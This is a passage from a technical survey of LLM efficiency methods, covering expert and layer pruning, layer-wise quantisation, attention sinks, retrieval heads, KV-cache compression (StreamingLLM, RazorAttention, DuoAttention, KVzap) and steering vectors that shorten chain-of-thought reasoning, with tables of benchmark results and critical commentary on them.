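A few components are so important that almost any pruning scheme must keep them. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. Most experts are idle on any one token, so removing some mainly saves memory. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the Qwen3-30B-A3B model depends heavily on three of its 6,144 experts. Removing those three cut the model's score on grade-school mathematics from 89.6% to 42.4%. Removing experts at random had no measurable effect on average over five attempts.

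The damage was greater in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Removing ten of its 15,677 experts lowered its score on the MATH-500 problems from 97.6% to 4.0%, and it solved none of the harder competition problems. But its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 3.33 to 5.18. This is better evidence than the GPT-2 study that an ordinary quality score can fail to reveal severe damage.

Su and colleagues also traced the cause. The super experts sit in the first few layers and write extremely large values into the residual stream. Later attention heads rely on these values to form attention sinks, tokens that receive much of the attention despite carrying little relevant information. Without the super experts, the sinks collapse and attention spreads to the wrong tokens. The same experts stood out on every type of text the researchers tried, and further training did not change which ones they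 were.

Output size is enough to find most candidate super experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the three largest peak outputs were 744, 540 and 430, and the next was 63.5. Some experts in the final layers also produce extreme values but matter much less, because they do not help create the large values that persist through the network. The definition of a super expert therefore includes a condition on the layer, an improvement on the magnitude score that clearly came from understanding the mechanism.

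### Giving sensitive layers more precision

Engineers can also keep every component and store its weights with fewer bits, which is called quantisation. Zhang and colleagues describe several methods that measure how sensitive each layer is to this and give the more sensitive layers more bits. Some of these methods look for unusually large weights or for layers that shift the residual stream a lot. Another, LSAQ, applies the unembedding matrix to each layer's hidden states, as the logit lens does, and compares the sets of tokens that score highest at each layer. Two sets of ten tokens that share eight contain twelve distinct tokens, so their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67.

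Suppose an engineer stores the 8 most sensitive layers of Llama-3.1-8B with 8 bits per weight, the other 24 with 4 bits, and the unembedding matrix with 16. The chip then reads about 5.4 GB per token instead of 15 GB, so a single user could get answers up to 2.8 times as fast. With all 32 layers at 4 bits, it would read 4.5 GB. Most of the saving comes from quantisation itself, and the engineer uses the sensitivity score only to choose which layers get the extra 0.9 GB.

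Removing layers seems to lower accuracy more than quantisation does, relative to how much memory each saves. In Men and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, 4-bit quantisation lowered the MMLU score from 45.4% to 44.9%, while removing 27.1% of the layers lowered it to 44.0%. Quantisation cuts the size of the weights it applies to by three quarters, whereas removing the layers cut the size of the model by little more than a quarter. Using both lowered the score to 42.4% or 41.2%, depending on the order.

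### Magnitude scores under the name of interpretability

Zhang and colleagues classify Block Influence, LayerSkip, super experts and layer-specific precision as mechanistic interpretability in their survey, mostly as "magnitude analysis". They also write that LayerSkip skips layers with learnable gates, but it adds no such modules. The field has already made models much faster if measuring the size of an activation counts as interpretability. There is much less evidence of this here under a stricter definition, which requires a tested account of what a component does. That evidence is the explanation of super experts and, to a lesser degree, the use of the logit lens and the slowly changing residual stream.

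Engineers settle for magnitude scores partly because exhaustive causal tests would take far too much compute. Removing each of 32 layers on its own takes only 32 runs over the sample text, and Men and colleagues found that the damage roughly followed Block Influence. But there are about 10.5 million ways to remove 8 of the 32 layers, and far more ways to choose among a model's neurons.

Magnitude scores don't show which tasks pruning will harm. In GPT-2, the heads with the smallest query weights included a disproportionate number of the heads that write the correct name, so pruning by size removed heads that this task needed. An engineer who knew the circuit could have kept them, but would also have needed to know the circuits for every other task the model has to do.

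## Attention head roles and the cost of long contexts

When contexts are long, a model spends much of its decoding time rereading the KV cache. Researchers understand how attention heads use this cache better than they understand most of a model's internals. Many heads attend mainly to the first few tokens and the most recent ones, while a minority retrieve facts from anywhere in the text. Software could therefore delete most of the cache for the first group and keep all of it for the second. Of all the attempts to save time or memory, this one arguably depends most on knowing what particular parts of a model do.

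### Why deleting the first tokens breaks a model

The simplest way to limit the cache is to keep only the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that this can make a model's predictions far worse as soon as the first token drops out of the cache. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when the cache held the 1,024 most recent tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent.

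The opening words of a book are little help in predicting the text 200 pages later. To test whether the meaning of the first tokens mattered, Xiao, Tian and colleagues replaced the first four with line breaks. Perplexity was still only 5.60, so the model needs something at the start of the text to attend to, regardless of its meaning.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues explain this with the softmax function, which forces a head's attention weights to sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant. The unused weight has to go somewhere, and the first token is a convenient place because every later token can attend to it. They called a token that collects this weight an attention sink.

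Suppose a head attends to 1,000 tokens, and the first has a score of 8 while the others have a score of 0. Since e⁸ is about 2,981 and e⁰ is 1, the first token receives 2,981 / (2,981 + 999), or 75% of the attention, and the other 999 share the remaining 25%. If the software deletes the first token, those 999 share 100%, so each weight becomes four times as large, and the head writes four times as much of their values into the residual stream. In Llama-2-7B, heads attend heavily to the first token in every layer after the first two, so deleting it causes this error in almost every layer.

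The damage varies a lot between models. These are the perplexities for different numbers of initial tokens, with a total cache of 4,096 tokens for Llama and 2,048 for the others:

| Model | No initial tokens | One | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,360 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Keeping four tokens takes almost no extra memory or computation and lets these models write fluently for millions of tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues report that their method, StreamingLLM, is up to 22.2 times faster than a slow method that recomputes the whole window for every new token. StreamingLLM doesn't give the model a longer memory, so the model can't answer a question about a passage that the software has deleted.

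Models produce sinks in different ways. In the mixture-of-experts models discussed earlier, a few super experts write the extreme values that the sinks depend on. In GPT-2 small, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found that removing just the constant term from the queries sharply weakened the sink. Llama models have no such term but develop sinks anyway. An engineer who only wants to shorten the cache can ignore these differences and keep the first four tokens.

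### Sinks in the design of new models

Designers can add a dedicated token to absorb a model's unused attention. Xiao, Tian and colleagues trained small models of 160 million weights with an extra learned token at the start of every text. With that token and 1,023 recent ones in the cache, perplexity was 18.01. An ordinary model's perplexity was 18.49 with one initial token in the cache and 18.05 with two. The benefit was small, but it showed that a model can learn to use a single dedicated sink.

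OpenAI put a version of this into its open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned number b for each head, which joins the denominator of the softmax. If sᵢ is the score of token i, its weight is

e^(sᵢ) / (e^b + e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

With b = 8 and 1,000 tokens that all score 0, about 75% of the attention goes to no token. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the software discards this share without scaling up the rest. The model card cites the work on attention sinks as a precedent for this design. Another model, MiMo-V2-Flash, has the same kind of learned number, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026).

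Half of the layers in gpt-oss attend only to the latest 128 tokens. For gpt-oss-120b, this reduces the cache at 131,072 tokens from 9 GiB to about 4.5 GiB. An ordinary sink at the start of the text would soon fall outside these windows, so the learned sink probably helps the windowed layers work well, but the saving comes from the windows. OpenAI credits the pattern of alternating windowed and full-attention layers to GPT-3, which had no learned sinks, so the pattern doesn't strictly require them.

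The learned number may not completely replace the first token. It lets a head write less to the residual stream, but it has no value vector, so the head can't use it to write a constant there. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that gpt-oss still uses the first token to write that constant. In gpt-oss-20b, the first token's share of attention rises and falls from layer to layer, perhaps because only the full-attention layers can attend to it late in a text.

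*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes another way to remove the sink. The model multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, which it computes from the current token. When a head has nothing useful to add, the gate can reduce its output to near zero, so the head no longer needs a sink. Dense and mixture-of-experts models trained with these gates on 3.5 trillion tokens had no attention sink. Alibaba has since used gated attention in its Qwen3-Next models. The paper's main argument for the gates is that they improve training, partly by adding a nonlinear step.

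### How researchers found retrieval heads

StreamingLLM treats all heads alike, so it loses any fact in the deleted part of the text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that retrieve facts from earlier in the text. They hid a sentence in 1,000 to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the model a question that only that sentence answered. One hidden sentence said that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

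As the model wrote its answer, they recorded which token each head attended to most. If that token was in the hidden sentence and was the same as the one the model was writing, they counted it as copied by the head. A head's retrieval score is

retrieval score = tokens copied by the head / tokens in the hidden sentence

"Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality" scores each attention head by the share of tokens it copies from a target passage in the context to the output, so a head that copies 9 of 10 tokens scores 0.9. It averages the scores over about 600 tests and defines a retrieval head as one that scores above 0.1 on average. Only 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold in each model tested from the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored zero.

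This score only measures where heads attend, so Wenhao Wu and colleagues also ablated the heads. Removing the 20 highest-scoring of the 1,024 heads in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B reduced its result on the hidden-sentence test to 63.6%, compared with 94.7% after removing 20 random heads. The model still wrote fluent answers, but they were wrong, such as advising the user to go to the beach. In some of these errors, the remaining retrieval heads had failed to locate the fact and attended instead to the start of the text, which served as an attention sink.

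The effect also appeared on more realistic questions about recent news articles. Removing 50 retrieval heads from Mistral-7B-Instruct lowered its score by 9.2 points and removing 100 lowered it by 23.1 points, while removing random heads made no significant difference.

The evidence on reasoning is less clear. On grade-school mathematics with written reasoning, removing 100 retrieval heads cut accuracy from 45.1% to 2.0%, but removing 100 random heads also cut it to 21.3%, so much of the loss comes from removing that many heads of any kind. Without written reasoning, removing retrieval heads seemed to do no harm, but the model solved only 2.5% of the problems with all its heads intact. MMLU is a better test of answering without written reasoning because the model started at 57.0%. Removing 100 retrieval heads lowered its score to 54.0%.

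Retrieval heads also stayed mostly the same when a model was fine-tuned for chat or for longer contexts, with correlations above 0.8 between the scores before and after. So engineers could probably reuse a base model's list of retrieval heads for its fine-tuned versions, but not for models from another family, where the correlations were close to zero.

### RazorAttention

Wenhao Wu and colleagues suggested that software might delete the other heads' cache, but left this to future work. Within months of their 2024 preprint, Tang, Lin and colleagues tried it at Huawei in *RazorAttention* (2024). They also credit earlier interpretability research on induction heads, which help GPT-2 notice a repeated name.

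Their way of finding the heads needs no real text:

1. Generate 2,500 random tokens and repeat the sequence four times.
2. Measure how much each head attends to an earlier copy of the current token. The 1% of heads that do this most are "echo heads".
3. Measure how much each head attends to the token that followed the earlier copy. The 14% that do this most are the induction heads.
4. Keep the full cache for both groups. For every other head, keep the first four tokens and a recent stretch, which is 4,000 tokens or a fifth of the text, whichever is longer.
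5. Replace the tokens deleted from each of these other heads with one "compensation token", which holds the average of their keys and the average of their values.

For texts over 20,000 tokens, 15% of the heads keep their full cache and the other 85% keep a fifth of theirs, so the total shrinks to 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 32% of its original size. The cache shrinks less on shorter texts. At 8,000 tokens, the recent stretch kept by the 85% is half of the text, so 57.5% of the cache remains.

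A control experiment supports the explanation based on head roles. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat scored 40.8% on questions about long documents when every head kept only the most recent 4,000 tokens. Restoring the full cache for the retrieval heads raised the score to 45.5%, close to the 46.9% with nothing deleted. Restoring it for random heads instead gave 40.7%.

Tang and colleagues also found that protecting only the 3% to 6% of heads with high retrieval scores was not enough. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat scored 69.5% on the hidden-sentence test with 6% of its heads protected, 86.6% with 15% protected, and 87.1% with the full cache, so heads that rarely copy anything can still contribute to finding a fact.

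### DuoAttention

Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, chose the heads by measuring what happens to the model's output when a head can't see the middle of the text. Each head gets a trainable number α between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

α × (attention over all tokens) + (1 − α) × (attention over the first and recent tokens)

Every α starts at 1. Training lowers the α values as far as possible while keeping the model's weights fixed and its output close to the original. This takes a few hours on eight A100s because there are few α values to train (256 in Llama-3-8B). Heads that end with a high α keep the full cache. The others, which Xiao, Tang and colleagues call streaming heads, keep only the first and most recent tokens (64 and 256, respectively, in the long-context tests).

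The training texts contain ten random passphrases of 32 words each, which the model must repeat at the end. Training on ordinary text worked much worse, because a model can usually predict the next word from the last few sentences. Picking heads by where they attend, as RazorAttention does, also worked worse on Mistral-7B, even with the same passphrases.

The savings depend on whether attention heads share keys and values. In Llama-2-7B each head has its own, whereas in Llama-3-8B groups of four share them. These are the largest improvements on one A100:

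| | Llama-2-7B, no sharing | Llama-3-8B, groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that keep the full cache | 25% | 50% |
| Memory in decode | 2.55 times less | 1.67 times less |
| Decode speed | 2.18 times as fast | 1.50 times as fast |
| Prefill speed | 1.73 times as fast | 1.63 times as fast |

Sharing keys and values between heads makes the method less effective, because a group must keep its full cache if any of its four heads needs it. If 15% of heads were retrieval heads, scattered at random, about 48% of groups (1 − 0.85⁴) would contain at least one. Most newer models share keys and values, so the Llama-3-8B column better shows what an engineer could expect today.

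These gains came with little loss of quality. With half the cache, Llama-3-70B scored 79.35% on MMLU and 47.1% on a programming test, compared with 79.38% and 47.9% with the full cache. StreamingLLM, also with half the cache, scored 5.6% on the programming test.

Xiao, Tang and colleagues also fitted 3.3 million tokens for Llama-3-8B onto a single A100, 6.4 times as many as before, by combining DuoAttention with quantisation. Most of this increase comes from quantisation, because storing the cache with 4 bits per number rather than 16 makes it four times smaller. The other changes account for the remaining factor of about 1.6.

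### What a smaller cache saves for one user and for many

The maximum speed-ups apply to very long texts. At 32,768 tokens, the cache of Llama-3.1-8B takes up 4.3 GB per user and the weights take up 16 GB. The table shows how much data the chip must read in each decoding step, and how much that falls if a method halves the cache:

| Users | Full cache | Half the cache | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
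| 1 | 20.3 GB | 18.1 GB | 1.12 times |
| 4 | 33.2 GB | 24.6 GB | 1.35 times |
| 16 | 84.7 GB | 50.4 GB | 1.68 times |

The hardware reads the weights once for all users but reads each user's cache separately, so the benefit grows with the number of users and approaches a factor of two. It depends only on the total number of tokens in the cache. Sixteen users with 2,048 tokens each would benefit exactly as much as one user with 32,768, a reduction by a factor of 1.12. For one user with a short conversation, the gain is under 1%.

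A smaller cache also lets one chip serve more users at once. An A100 with 80 GB of memory has 64 GB left after loading the weights, enough for 14 full caches of this size or 29 halved ones. Each step reads 78 GB for 29 users with halved caches and 76 GB for 14 users with full ones, so halving the caches generates twice as many tokens in about the same time. A company with many customers waiting benefits more from this than from faster responses for each user.

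These figures assume that memory traffic sets the speed and that the software handles the two kinds of cache without extra delay. DuoAttention nearly avoids that delay because it fixes in advance which heads keep full caches. The software reorders the heads once to group those with full caches, then keeps two regular blocks of memory in each layer.

### A learned score for every token

DuoAttention makes one decision per head and applies it to every text. *KVzap* (Jégou and Jeblick, 2026), from Nvidia, is more flexible because it decides separately for each token. It builds on an older method, KVzip, in which the model reads a prompt and then repeats it. If a head gives a token little attention during the repetition, KVzip deletes that token's key and value from the head's cache. The repetition makes KVzip too slow for normal use.

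KVzap trains a small network in each layer to predict the result from the residual stream, so the model never has to repeat anything. The score it predicts is the largest value, over the repetition, of

attention to the token × length of what the head writes because of it / length of the residual stream

KVzap predicts a magnitude score for each key-value pair. The score is well designed because it accounts for both how much attention a token receives and how much the token adds to the residual stream. KVzap deletes every pair whose predicted score is below a fixed threshold, except those of the latest 128 tokens. The predictions explain roughly 63% to 77% of the variation in the logarithm of the score, and making them adds at most 1.1% to the computation.

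Jégou and Jeblick report that KVzap made the cache two to four times smaller with negligible loss of accuracy. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it deleted 68% of the cache on RULER, a set of long-context tasks, and the score fell from 95.69% to 95.55%. On LongBench, which uses mostly real documents, it deleted 62% and the score fell from 45.25% to 44.65%. KVzap beat 15 other methods, including DuoAttention, on Nvidia's own leaderboard.

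That leaderboard uses texts of about 4,000 tokens, but the method is designed for hundreds of thousands, so the ranking might differ for longer texts. KVzap's result on 30 competition problems also looks better than it is. Qwen3-8B solved 77% of them at least once in four attempts, with or without KVzap, but the average number of problems solved per attempt fell from 20 to 18 with KVzap. That drop could be chance with so few problems, but it's a reason not to rely on the more forgiving at-least-once score.

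Jégou and Jeblick didn't measure KVzap's speed or actual memory use. KVzap leaves a different number of tokens in each head's cache, and turning this uneven reduction into real savings requires specialised software. DuoAttention compresses less but has measured speed-ups, so it isn't clear which method is better for someone who has to run a model.

### Why serving engines have been slow to adopt cache pruning

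In January 2026, Jégou and Jeblick wrote that none of the dozens of proposed ways to prune the cache was part of vLLM, SGLang or TensorRT-LLM, three of the main serving engines. They attribute this to the trade-off between speed and accuracy. They say a practical method has to be fast, work in both prefill and decode, fit the optimised attention software that engines already use, and lose little accuracy on any task. An engine may have added such a method since, but research groups were still testing pruning in their own software later in the year.

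The research system *LServe* (2025) uses head roles, an idea from DuoAttention. It keeps separate memory tables for the heads that need the full context and for the streaming heads.

Changes to the model itself spread more easily, because an engine that runs gpt-oss has to support its windows and learned sinks. Jégou and Jeblick list several such changes that shrink the cache, including the windows in gpt-oss-120b, which halve it, and those in Gemma 3, which shrink it by a factor of six. Developers train these models with the smaller cache from the start, so nobody has to work out afterwards which heads can work without the full cache.

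Another proposal avoids deleting information. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, point out that a layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream, so software could store the stream and recompute them exactly. They confirm this on models with up to 4 billion weights. For Gemma 3 4B, they compare 5 KB for one residual vector with 136 KB for a token's keys and values. The claim that nothing is lost is sound, but the saving looks much too optimistic, because the stream changes from layer to layer and their formula uses the stream at each layer. Storing it for all 34 layers would take 170 KB, more than the cache it replaces. Storing it for one layer takes 5 KB, but the model must then rerun the later layers to recover their keys and values.

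### Different rules for different layers

Engineers can also vary the treatment by layer instead of by head. In *Exploring a Layer-Wise Design Space for KV Cache Eviction* (June 2026), Fei, Liang and colleagues assigned existing pruning methods to different layers. A benefit seemed plausible because, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the number of tokens that receive 90% of the attention varies 142-fold between layers. They applied each method to sample texts, measured how much it changed the model's behaviour, and gave each layer the method that seemed to suit it.

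The gain on LongBench was only 0.26 points for Llama and 0.27 for Qwen3-8B. To test whether placement mattered, Fei and colleagues shuffled the same set of methods among the layers 99 times. Their arrangement ranked second out of 100, which would happen by luck only about 2% of the time, but it beat the average shuffle by just 0.31 points. On RULER, the mixture scored 16 points above one standard method but slightly below another, TOVA, applied to every layer. Layers evidently differ, but one good method applied to every layer captures most of the benefit.

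Some related methods pick the important tokens at one layer and discard the rest in all later layers. *Adaptive Layer Selection for Layer-Wise Token Pruning in LLM Inference* (Taniguchi, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the right layer depends on the task. Choosing at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B works for ordinary questions but fails when the model must find one entry in a long list of similar ones, because attention settles on the right entry only in deeper layers. The paper's method selects tokens once their ranking stops changing from layer to layer, which improves accuracy on hard tasks but slows prefill.

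### What head roles still contribute

Many rival methods use attention to judge which tokens matter, but attention can miss tokens that the answer depends on. In *Learning What Matters*, Allchin (2026) tested small models on a task with three linked records, where the first points to the second and the second points to the third, which holds the answer. In some models, attention when the model answered covered the first and last records but missed the middle one, because the model had already followed that link in earlier layers. With a selector trained to imitate this attention, accuracy ranged from 36% to 98%, depending on the model. With a selector trained on the records that the answer depended on, which Allchin checked by masking the text, accuracy was at least 99%.

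The models in that experiment had only 10.7 million weights, and the result only partly carries over to ordinary pretrained models. On a similar task with those models, none of Allchin's selectors recovered the whole chain. KVzip also did better on questions about natural text. But the experiment supports DuoAttention's approach of testing how the output changes instead of relying on where a head attends.

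DuoAttention depends partly on interpretability. Its training could find the important heads even if nobody knew what they did, but earlier findings about heads determined what Xiao, Tang and colleagues trained and how. They knew from attention sinks that streaming heads must keep the first tokens, and from retrieval heads that the training texts should require the model to find distant facts. In their tests, the method got worse when either choice was removed. Newer methods still use differences between heads. For example, Lin, Li and colleagues argue in *LycheeDecode* that sharing one set of important tokens across layers harms the model because different heads have different roles.

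Choosing what to keep by head also preserves facts that nobody has asked about yet. Tang and colleagues added two unrelated sentences to an 8,000-token document and asked Qwen1.5-7B-Chat about each in turn. A method that keeps the tokens with the most attention so far had deleted both sentences. With another method, which chooses tokens after the first question arrives, the model answered that question but failed the second. With RazorAttention, it answered both because the retrieval heads still had access to the whole document.

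## Experiments that use steering to shorten or speed up generation

Pruning the cache reduces the computation needed for each token, but the model still writes as many tokens as before. Reasoning models write many tokens because they produce a long chain of thought before they answer, often checking the same result several times. A steering vector that shortens the reasoning could save a lot of time with almost no extra computation, as long as the answers stay correct.

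### Steering away from reflection

Researchers usually build a brevity vector as a difference in means, either between concise and verbose solutions or between different kinds of step within a solution. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, compared steps:

1. Let the model solve 1,000 training problems, and split each solution at the blank lines.
2. Label each step by its wording. As *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) spells out the rules, a step is a "transition" if it starts with "Alternatively" or contains a phrase such as "another approach". It is a "reflection" if it starts with "Wait" or contains a phrase such as "let me check". Every other step is an "execution" step.
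3. Record the activation at the blank line that ends each step. Subtract the average for reflections and transitions from the average for execution steps.
4. While the model writes, add the resulting vector at every blank line, where the model is about to choose how the next step begins.

Chen and colleagues chose this contrast because wrong solutions contained more reflections and transitions than right ones to problems of similar difficulty. This doesn't show that reflection causes mistakes, since a model that is stuck has more reason to check its work. They also tried a simpler method that leaves the activations alone and lowers the logits of words such as "wait" and "alternatively". These are the results on MATH-500 for two Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to reason like its larger R1 model, and for Alibaba's QwQ:

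| Model | Unchanged | Penalty on words | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.0%, 4,526 tokens | 76.6%, 3,340 tokens | 78.0%, 3,154 tokens |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.8%, 3,389 tokens | 87.4%, 2,807 tokens | 89.4%, 2,661 tokens |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 90.4%, 2,113 tokens | 89.4%, 1,966 tokens | 91.0%, 1,716 tokens |

In the two smaller models, the penalty on words saved at least 80% as many tokens as SEAL did. SEAL's vector had a clearer advantage in QwQ. A vector made from mathematics problems also worked on programming problems, where it cut the 7B model's tokens by 13% and raised its accuracy from 44.5% to 51.7%.

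The smallest model's gain of 11 points probably comes mostly from escaping loops. Chen and colleagues always took the most probable token, which makes repetition more likely. In *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching*, Li, Bergner and colleagues (2026) ran the same model in the same way with a limit of 10,000 tokens. It got 66.6% of the problems right. Its answers averaged 4,785 tokens overall but 2,390 when correct, so the wrong answers must have averaged about 9,560, and most of them probably reached the limit. Steering that ends a loop helps such a model a lot without improving its mathematics, as with GPT-6 Astra's edit of Qwen.

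### Efficiency Steering

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Exploiting the Inherent Efficiency within Large Reasoning Models*, compared whole solutions. They had several models answer each of 7,500 problems eight times and found that the longest correct solution was often more than twice as long as the shortest. To make their steering vector, they took 1,000 short and 1,000 long correct solutions to grade-school problems and computed the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token of the reasoning. They added the vector only once, at the last token of the prompt, and it affected later tokens through the KV cache.

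The table shows four of the seven models they tested. AIME is a much harder competition than MATH-500:

| Model | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | Saved | AIME 2025 accuracy | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.2% → 92.6% | 3,496 → 2,560 | 27% | 35.0% → 41.7% | 24% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 93.4% → 92.2% | 3,280 → 2,505 | 24% | 42.5% → 44.2% | 4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 89.4% → 88.0% | 3,820 → 3,077 | 19% | 31.7% → 40.0% | 11% |
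| QwQ-32B | 96.4% → 96.2% | 3,886 → 3,161 | 19% | 64.2% → 65.8% | 10% |

If the time per token stays the same, token savings of 27% and 19% make decoding about 1.37 and 1.23 times as fast. The experiments used random sampling and a limit of 32,768 tokens, so looping was less of a problem. Under these conditions, the 1.5B model scored 83.4% without steering, more than it scored with SEAL's vector in the earlier test.

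Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose in all seven models. But the competition has only 30 problems, and Zhao and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for each model, so some of the rise may be due to chance or to that choice. On a larger set of problems, stronger steering made the 7B model's reasoning steadily shorter, and reversing the vector made it longer. An engineer can therefore adjust reasoning length by degrees, like the answer length that Stolfo and colleagues steered.

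### Activation-Steered Compression and its measured speed

In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) paired a model's own verbose reasoning on each of 50 problems with a concise solution, mostly formulas, that GPT-4o wrote. They averaged the difference in last-token activations across the pairs and added that average to the model's activations at every token it generated.

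They also derived a steering strength from theory instead of searching for one. For weak steering, the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the vector is at most about

¼ α² ‖Jv‖²

where Jv is the change in the logits per unit of steering. Setting this equal to a limit ε gives

α = 2√ε / ‖Jv‖

They use ε = 0.001, so if ‖Jv‖ is 0.2, the strength is about 0.32, which they reduce a little to allow for nonlinearity. The limit isn't a firm guarantee, because they use the median of ‖Jv‖ over 50 activations, and about half of those respond more strongly. It also applies to one token at a time, so small changes over thousands of tokens can add up to a much shorter answer.

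Their results on MATH-500 include a prompt called Chain of Draft, which tells the model to keep each step to at most five words:

| Model | Unchanged | Chain of Draft prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.8%, 3,984 tokens | 88.2%, 1,852 tokens | 89.0%, 1,543 tokens |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 89.2%, 3,554 tokens | 88.8%, 3,028 tokens | 89.2%, 2,353 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 93.8%, 4,508 tokens | 93.8%, 3,400 tokens | 94.2%, 2,222 tokens |

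Steering cut the number of tokens by 61%, 34% and 51% with no loss of accuracy. The prompt achieved most of that reduction in the 7B model but less than half of it in the other two. Azizi and colleagues took their 50 problems from the datasets they tested on, which could make the method look better than it is. A check with a vector from grade-school problems suggests that this mattered little, since the 7B model still scored 88.8% on MATH-500 with 1,631 tokens.

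The speed measurement is harder to accept. The paper reports that, with steering, the 8B model finished its MATH-500 answers 2.73 times as fast on an Nvidia A6000. Steering doesn't speed up the generation of individual tokens, so the model's 34% cut in tokens explains a speed-up of only about 1.5 times. The 7B model's 61% cut would explain a speed-up of 2.6 times, so the speed measurements and the token counts may come from different runs or models.

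The conference version by Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) replaces the difference in means with a vector trained on 100 pairs and enforces the KL limit during training. It reports up to 69.4% fewer tokens across five sets of problems with no loss of accuracy and, as in the earlier version, a 2.7-times speed-up for an 8B model on MATH-500.

### Three corrections to the brevity vector

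The same vector can push some activations too far. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) argues that pushing a model away from overthinking without a defined target can lead to underthinking, where the model stops before solving the problem. Manifold Steering, flow matching and VERS each change a different part of the steering method.

Manifold Steering, which Yao Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025, tries to remove noise from the vector. According to the survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025), they found that overthinking occupies a small number of dimensions in activation space. A difference in means has an entry in every dimension, including many that reflect only the particular texts in the sample. Manifold Steering therefore keeps only the part of the vector inside the small space:

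v′ = UUᵀv

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors found by principal component analysis. If the noise were equally strong in all directions, keeping 10 of 4,096 directions would remove 99.8% of its squared length. But real activations vary most along the directions that the analysis selects, so the true reduction is probably much smaller. The method also adjusts the steering strength to the current activation.

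Yawei Li and colleagues use flow matching to correct the spread of the activations as well as their average. Suppose verbose activations average 0 with a standard deviation of 3, and concise ones average 4 with a standard deviation of 1. Adding 4 to every verbose activation gives the right average but leaves the standard deviation at 3, so many of them land where concise activations rarely fall. Replacing each verbose activation x with 4 + x/3 corrects both the average and the standard deviation.

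Their method, FlowSteer, learns such a rule in thousands of dimensions. During training, the software blends a verbose activation x₀ with a concise one x₁:

x(t) = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

A small network learns to predict the direction of travel, x₁ − x₀, from x(t) and t. To steer, the software starts at the model's current activation and follows the predicted direction in small steps from t = 0 to t = 1. In the 7B model, this steering reduced a measure of the distance to concise activations from 577 to 105, while SEAL's constant vector reduced it to 517.

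Both methods steer at the same layer and the same blank lines, so the comparison isolates the form of the intervention. The table gives averages over five sets of mathematics and programming problems, with times measured on A100s:

| Method | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.5%, 5,327 tokens, 141 s | 81.4%, 5,446 tokens, 197 s |
| Chain of Draft prompt | 68.3%, 4,942 tokens, 131 s | 84.2%, 4,943 tokens, 178 s |
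| SEAL | 73.1%, 4,605 tokens, 124 s | 82.4%, 5,072 tokens, 185 s |
| FlowSteer | 74.5%, 4,181 tokens, 113 s | 87.1%, 4,922 tokens, 190 s |

FlowSteer made the 7B model 1.24 times as fast. QwQ generated the fewest tokens with FlowSteer, but it finished sooner with the prompt or SEAL because FlowSteer's extra network slowed generation from 27.7 to 25.9 tokens per second. QwQ's gain in accuracy is also less certain than it looks, because most of it comes from four more correct answers on a 30-question competition and four more on a 40-question one, in a single run. Yawei Li and colleagues also report the best setting they found for each steering method.

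*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) keeps the vector fixed but specifies it differently. It uses a pair of trained models: one describes an activation in words, and the other turns a description back into an activation. Vitenko chose 35 places in one solution where Qwen3-1.7B was about to express self-doubt. The description of each activation ends with a prediction of what the model will write next. Vitenko replaced each prediction with a prediction of an ordinary next step, converted both versions of the description back into activations, and averaged the differences to get the vector. This method doesn't need a collection of contrasting solutions, but training the two models takes far more text than computing a difference in means.

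The software adds the vector at paragraph breaks after the first 256 tokens. In a test on 400 MATH problems, all the methods saved tokens and lost some accuracy:

| Method on Qwen3-1.7B | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| VERS | 32.2% | −3.1 |
| VERS at half strength | 29.8% | −1.6 |
| SEAL, tuned | 18.6% | −1.8 |
| Ban on doubt words where VERS steers | 24.8% | −2.6 |
| Ban on doubt words everywhere | 30.5% | −5.1 |
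| DEER, which stops the reasoning early | 37.6% | −2.9 |

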